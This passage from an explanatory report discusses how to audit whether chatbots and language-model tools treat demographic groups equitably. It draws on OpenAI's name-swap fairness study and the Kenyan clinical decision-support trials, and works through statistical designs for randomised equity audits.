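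| An audit needs | A child protection agency has | A chatbot provider has | What could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defined decision | Investigate a report or close it | Requests of every kind, many with no decision attached | Audit one use at a time, such as advice on benefit claims |
| A known population | Every child named in a report | Whoever has an account this year | An organisation that offers the system to all its clients |
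| A comparison without the tool | Earlier decisions, or families whose scores staff could not see | Almost none, because people without access can use a rival chatbot | Random access within one service |
| An outcome that someone else records | Hospital and court records | Ratings and follow-up messages from some users | Linked records, or calls by people who don't know who had the tool |
| Known group membership | Race, sex and age in most files | A first name in some chats | Clients' own answers, or a survey of volunteers |
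| Enough cases | Thousands of reports, sometimes few from a minority group | Millions of chats, few with a known outcome | Several services running the same trial |

Changes in who uses a system can mislead a provider even if it has millions of chats. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues report in *How People Use ChatGPT* that ChatGPT's early users were disproportionately male, but that the gender gap has since narrowed dramatically. If women's chats about health seemed to end better in one year than in the year before, the model might have improved, or the women who had just joined might have had simpler problems.

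A provider can also compare two versions of its model by giving each to a random half of its users. This comparison shows which version treats groups more equally, but not whether people are better off with a chatbot than without one.

Another organisation often holds the missing information. A clinic or benefits office knows who its clients are and may learn what happened to them, while the provider has the model and can rerun old requests. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that, until a system's uses are known, providers and the organisations that deploy it should focus on gathering information that others can act on later, rather than trying to enforce fair outcomes in advance.

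### What OpenAI learned from its users' chats

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), published by OpenAI, was the first large fairness study of real chats. It used 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT Plus subscribers wrote in late 2023 and early January 2024. The researchers took the first message of each chat and generated new replies as if the user had a different name. They could not replay whole conversations, because a different first reply might have led the user to write something else.

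A language model then compared the replies. One difficulty was that a chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt by chance. For example, a user might ask for project ideas for "ECE", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the chatbot picks one at random for everybody, a quarter of the pairs will match education with a woman's name and engineering with a man's. Another quarter will do the reverse. The researchers therefore calculated:

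Net rate = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share that fit it in reverse

If 260 of 1,000 pairs fit the stereotype and 240 fit it in reverse, the net rate is 2%.

The net rate for gender was below 0.1% across a random sample of prompts. It was higher for some tasks, especially writing stories, where the older GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. Replies to different groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, clarity or other measures of quality.

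The results for race are less certain. When the researchers told the grading model which reply had gone to which group, it rated nearly any difference as harmful, often even after they swapped the groups. Hiding the groups reduced this problem, and the model's ratings then agreed closely with people's for gender but less closely for race.

The study also tests only one way a chatbot could treat users unequally, which is by responding differently to their names. ChatGPT had access to a user's name in about 15% of chats. Replaying a message under another name keeps its topic and style the same, so the test misses any disadvantage that comes from what people ask or how they write. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge this and say they could not determine the real-world effects of the differences they found.

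OpenAI still uses a smaller version of the test. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports results for over 600 prompts, which the company chose because they had produced a lot of bias in an older model, GPT-4o mini. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.0101, compared with 0.0072 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.0093 for GPT-5.2 Instant (lower is better), but the differences were not statistically meaningful. The test compares only male and female names, so the card gives no result for race. The test could also miss new kinds of bias because its prompts target an older model's weaknesses.

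### Analysing chats without reading them

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and arguments at home, so an audit that lets staff read their chats could become a form of surveillance. In the 2024 study, software removed identifying details and a language model labelled the chats. The researchers published only totals and generic descriptions, such as "debug code". Human raters saw chats from two public collections instead of private chats.

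The study of who uses ChatGPT also relied on an automated process. It covered 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

These methods protect users but make the results harder to check. Other researchers can repeat OpenAI's procedure on another chatbot, but cannot reproduce its numbers without the private data. People checked the grading model on public chats, and it might make different mistakes on private ones.

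A provider could let outside auditors write their own tests, then run those tests on its private data and return only totals. Amsterdam's officials did this for the journalists who examined the city's welfare model. The auditors would have to trust the totals, but the provider would not choose all the tests.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

The closest evidence on real harm comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda added a tool called AI Consult, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to its medical records system. The tool checks the record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice.

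*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied almost 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode", which stored its alerts without showing them. At first, both groups left serious alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits. By the end, the share was about 20% for clinicians who could see the alerts and still 40% for those who could not.

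Shadow mode would be useful in an equity audit because it records what the tool would have advised in every case. An auditor could check whether clinicians acted on the same alert equally often for rich and poor patients, and what happened to similar patients when clinicians did not see the alert.

To measure errors, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March, when Penda began encouraging its use, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In the month before, treatment errors had been only 4% lower, which could easily have been due to chance. Penda had spent that month adjusting the prompts and speeding up the software. It then coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. The study therefore measured the effect of the whole programme and can't show how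 much was due to the model.

The physicians could judge only what clinicians had written down. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the errors they avoided may have been omissions from the record rather than mistakes in care. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the tool group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. This difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not respond. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians.

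A later randomised trial in Penda's clinics measured outcomes more thoroughly. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians between April and July 2025. Research assistants called patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing which were in the tool group. A panel of Kenyan family physicians then decided whether treatment had failed, for example because the patient returned with the same symptoms or needed emergency care. Only about 1% of patients were lost to follow-up.

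Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the tool group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for the clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of the others.

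As in the earlier study, clinicians with the tool kept better records. But the trial found no clear benefit to patients within two weeks, so an auditor should not treat better records as proof of less harm. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts, reviewers considered 92% of the tool's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of cases.

### What the Kenyan studies show about groups

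Neither study offers much evidence about equity. In the first, Penda recorded each patient's sex and whether they paid in cash or had insurance, which might serve as a rough measure of income. Additional analyses adjust for these characteristics, but the main results do not compare the tool's effect by sex or payment method.

Such a comparison would have been imprecise anyway. The tool prevented about 7.2 treatment errors per 100 visits, with a standard error of about 1.7. With 56% of visits insured, the sample-size rule for changes in disparity gives a standard error of about 3.3 for the difference in effect between insured and cash patients. A difference of up to about 6.5 errors per 100 visits, almost as large as the tool's average effect, could therefore have been due to chance.

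Agweyu and colleagues found no evidence that the tool's effect varied by patients' sex or age or by the time of the visit. But fewer than 200 treatments failed in the whole trial. Judging from the published interval, the odds ratio for one sex would have had to be about twice that for the other for the difference to be statistically significant. The trial therefore can't show that women and men benefited equally. Agweyu and colleagues report no results by income or ethnicity.

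The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures. According to later simulations, detecting modest differences in rare events, such as hospital stays and deaths, would have required more than 100,000 patients. The researchers decided not to extend the trial.

### An audit design for an advice service

An organisation with more cases and a more common harm could learn more. Suppose a housing advice service handles 40,000 cases, 20% of them from a disadvantaged group. Its advisers can use a language model to check a client's papers and draft advice. The service counts a client as harmed if their landlord starts an eviction case within six months. It could run the audit as follows:

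1. Before the trial, publish the outcome, the groups and the planned calculation.
2. When clients register, ask which group they belong to. Then randomly switch the model on or off for each household, and keep that setting if the household returns.
3. Run the model in shadow mode for the control cases, and record what advisers see and do in the others.
4. Six months later, have someone who doesn't know the assignments look up every client in the court records.
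5. Compare all clients according to their assignment, whether or not the adviser used the model.

The last step gives the intention-to-treat effect. Suppose these are the results:

| | Cases with the model / without it | Harm without the model | Harm with the model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group | 4,000 / 4,000 | 10% | 8% | −2.0 points |
| Everyone else | 16,000 / 16,000 | 6% | 5.5% | −0.5 points |
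| Gap | | 4 points | 2.5 points | −1.5 points |

Harm fell in both groups, so the gap did not narrow at anyone's expense. To find the standard error of the change, the analyst calculates p(1 − p)/n for each of the four harm rates, adds the results and takes the square root:

√(0.10 × 0.90/4,000 + 0.08 × 0.92/4,000 + 0.06 × 0.94/16,000 + 0.055 × 0.945/16,000) = 0.0069

This is about 0.7 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the narrowing runs from 0.1 to 2.9 points. The model probably reduced the gap, but it may have closed anywhere from almost none of it to nearly three quarters.

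With only 4,000 cases, the standard error would be about 2.2 points. The interval around the same estimate would run from a widening of 2.8 points to a narrowing of 5.8, so the service could not tell whether the gap had widened or narrowed. A narrowing would have to be at least 4.3 points to be statistically significant, which is more than the entire original gap.

Even 40,000 cases may not be enough. If the true narrowing is 1.5 points, a trial of this size has only about a 58% chance of finding a significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 66,000 cases.

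Phoning 40,000 people is expensive, even if looking them up in court records is cheap. If the service needed interviews, it could contact everyone in the disadvantaged group and a random quarter of the others. This would cut the number of interviews from 40,000 to 16,000 and raise the standard error only from 0.7 to 0.8 points.

Advisers who handle some cases with the model on and others with it off might learn from it and give better advice even when it is off. In the first Kenyan study, the share of visits whose first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests they had learned to avoid common mistakes. Such learning would make the model's effect look smaller than it is.

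The service could avoid the problem by randomising advisers instead of clients, as Penda did. But one adviser's cases tend to have similar results, so they provide less information than the same number of independent cases. The Kenyan trial's planners therefore assumed they would need 1.5 times as many patients. If the same applied here, the standard error would rise to about 0.85 points and the result would no longer be significant. The loss of precision might be smaller in practice, because an adviser who is good with every client affects both groups, so much of that effect cancels out when the gap between them is calculated.

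### When the auditor has to guess people's groups

This design relies on clients to state their group. Chatbot providers rarely ask users for theirs, so a provider might try to infer it from users' names or from what they write.

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 7,481 real conversations by people who had described themselves in a survey. Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, had to choose each person's group. The scores below are roughly the percentage of correct answers.

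| | Kimi K2.6 | Always choosing the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70 | 59 |
| Gender | 59 | 50 |
| Ethnicity | 68 | 73 |
| Age | 51 | 53 |
| Education | 33 | 60 |

Kimi did better than the simple rule only for gender and English proficiency. For ethnicity, an auditor would be right more often by putting everyone in the largest group than by using Kimi, but would then have no groups to compare. Kimi might do better with more text from each person. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models inferred personal characteristics from social media posts almost as well as people did.

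To see how wrong guesses would affect the audit, suppose the advice service uses software to infer each client's group. The software correctly identifies 70% of the disadvantaged group and wrongly places 10% of other clients in it.

| | Actually disadvantaged | Actually not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled disadvantaged | 5,600 | 3,200 | 8,800 |
| Labelled other | 2,400 | 28,800 | 31,200 |

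Only 64% of the people labelled disadvantaged belong to that group, and so do 8% of the people labelled other. If the mistakes are unrelated to people's risk of harm or to how much the model helps them, then:

Measured change in gap = true change × (0.64 − 0.08)

The audit would show the true narrowing of 1.5 points as about 0.8, with a standard error of 0.6, so it would no longer be significant. It would also show the original gap as 2.2 points instead of 4.

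An auditor who knew the error rates could divide the estimate by 0.56 to recover the 1.5 points. This would increase the standard error by the same factor, to about 1.1 points. The service would need 2.7 times as many cases to match the precision it would get from asking people directly.

This correction fails if the software's mistakes are related to the outcome. Suppose the software mainly recognises recent immigrants, because their names are the most distinctive. If the model helps them less than other members of the group, perhaps because its advice is only in English, the corrected result will still be wrong for the group as a whole. An auditor should ask a random sample of clients for their actual group and check whether the software's mistakes are more common among people who came to harm.

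Researchers can avoid guessing users' characteristics by recruiting volunteers who report their own. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared how often AI agents completed tasks for white and Black Americans who spoke different dialects, with four tasks per participant. It also found that language models simulating users were unreliable substitutes for real people. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) compared how AI companions responded to users whose surveys showed different demographics and different levels of depression, anxiety and loneliness. Volunteers may not resemble all users, however.

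### Unequal advice without knowing the user's group

A model can treat groups differently without identifying which group someone belongs to. Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions about salaries, benefits, health, law and politics to the end of real conversations, and compared three open-weight models' answers across groups. Recommended salaries differed by $360 on average between the most distant groups, counting only statistically significant differences, and by $571 at most. In the other areas, the largest difference was about 5 percentage points.

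Individual conversations made a much larger difference, changing the recommended salary by up to $20,000. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's group did. If one group discusses job searches more often and another discusses travel, the two may get different salary advice even though the model cannot tell which group a user belongs to, and OpenAI's name test would miss that difference.

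The small average gaps are reassuring, but most of the answers were a single number or a yes or no, and nobody acted on them. To check whether the gaps matter in practice, an auditor could clear the earlier conversation for a random half of users before a high-stakes question, then compare what the two groups do.

### Which uses an auditor can test now

Medical triage is a good setting for measuring equity because each case ends in a defined choice, such as emergency care, an appointment or advice to stay at home. Hospital and death records can show who became seriously ill. Clinics usually record age and sex, but they might have to ask patients about income or ethnicity. Because serious harm is rare, several clinics would probably have to combine their trials.

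A service that advises people on benefits could randomise access like the housing service. The benefits agency would record who applied and how much they received. Nobody checks whether people who never apply are eligible, which creates a selective labels problem. The service could pay experts to assess the eligibility of a random sample of clients from each group, whether or not they applied. It could then measure the share of eligible people who received no benefits, without counting correct refusals as harms.

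Summaries of case files need a different comparison. Rickman found that one model described women's care needs less directly than men's, but did not test whether women received less care as a result. A council could randomly give care managers either the model's summary or the full notes, then compare the hours of care they approve for women and men with similar assessed needs. Hospital admissions and complaints over the next few months could help show whether any difference in hours mattered.

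Open-ended chat doesn't fit any of these designs. The same person may ask for a recipe, a cover letter and help with a violent partner, and no single outcome measure applies to all three. The 66 tasks in the 2024 OpenAI study covered only about a third of prompts. Even to measure the outcome of a cover letter, the provider would have to find out whether the user sent it and got the job.

A provider could still audit some parts of open-ended chat. It could invite users who ask about a rent dispute to join a study, randomly assign each participant one of two versions of the model, and ask a few months later whether they kept their homes. The result would apply only to volunteers with that problem, so it would not show that the chatbot is fair to everyone.

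### When the model changes during the trial

Providers often replace or adjust their models, so a year-long trial may cover several versions. Randomisation still allows a fair comparison if the service assigns people to both groups throughout the trial. But the result is an average over those versions, and the service may never use the same mix again.

Suppose the housing service's provider replaces the model halfway through the trial. The gap narrows by 2.5 points with the old version and 0.5 points with the new one. Each estimate is based on 20,000 cases and has a standard error of about 1 point. The 2-point difference between them has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the service can't tell whether the new version is worse or the difference is due to chance.

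The safest course is to keep the same version, prompts and settings until the trial ends. If the provider won't allow that, the service should record the version used in every case. It should also run the old and new models on the same stored cases and have experts check the answers that differ, separately for each group. This comparison could show whether the change was large enough to require a new trial, although it wouldn't measure harm. After the trial, the service could keep the model switched off for a small random share of clients to detect later changes in its effect, but a control group that small would reveal only large changes in the gap.

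Agweyu and colleagues used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and describe their results as a benchmark for that time. Newer models are much more capable and may have changed both the average benefit and how it is distributed.

### When the system acts for the user

An AI agent can fill in a form or book an appointment instead of only giving advice. This makes some outcomes easier to record, because the auditor can see whether the agent submitted the form. But a small difference between groups at each step can become a large difference by the end.

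Suppose an agent has to complete 20 steps to claim a benefit, and one mistake ruins the claim. If it gets each step right 99% of the time for one group and 98% for another, it will complete 82% of the first group's claims and 67% of the second group's. An audit of single steps would find a gap of 1 percentage point, but the gap in completed claims would be 15 points. Auditors should therefore randomise and measure whole tasks.

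Researchers have not yet shown how often this happens. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) found disparities when agents played members of different groups and chose between two options. Its researchers searched for such cases, so the results do not measure how common they are. They note that agents in real use may infer a person's characteristics and act over several steps, and leave open whether the disparities accumulate.

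Agents can also affect people in the control group. Suppose 200 patients want 100 appointments, and a trial gives half of them an agent that books a slot as soon as it opens. The patients with agents get 70 appointments and the others get 30. The trial would show a gain of 40 percentage points, but the clinic would still see only 100 people. If everyone had the same agent, the advantage would disappear.

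To measure the full effect, the researchers would have to randomise whole clinics or towns and compare everyone who needed an appointment, including people without an agent. That would leave far fewer independent units than randomising patients, so even a trial with many thousands of people might not show whether the gap between groups had changed.
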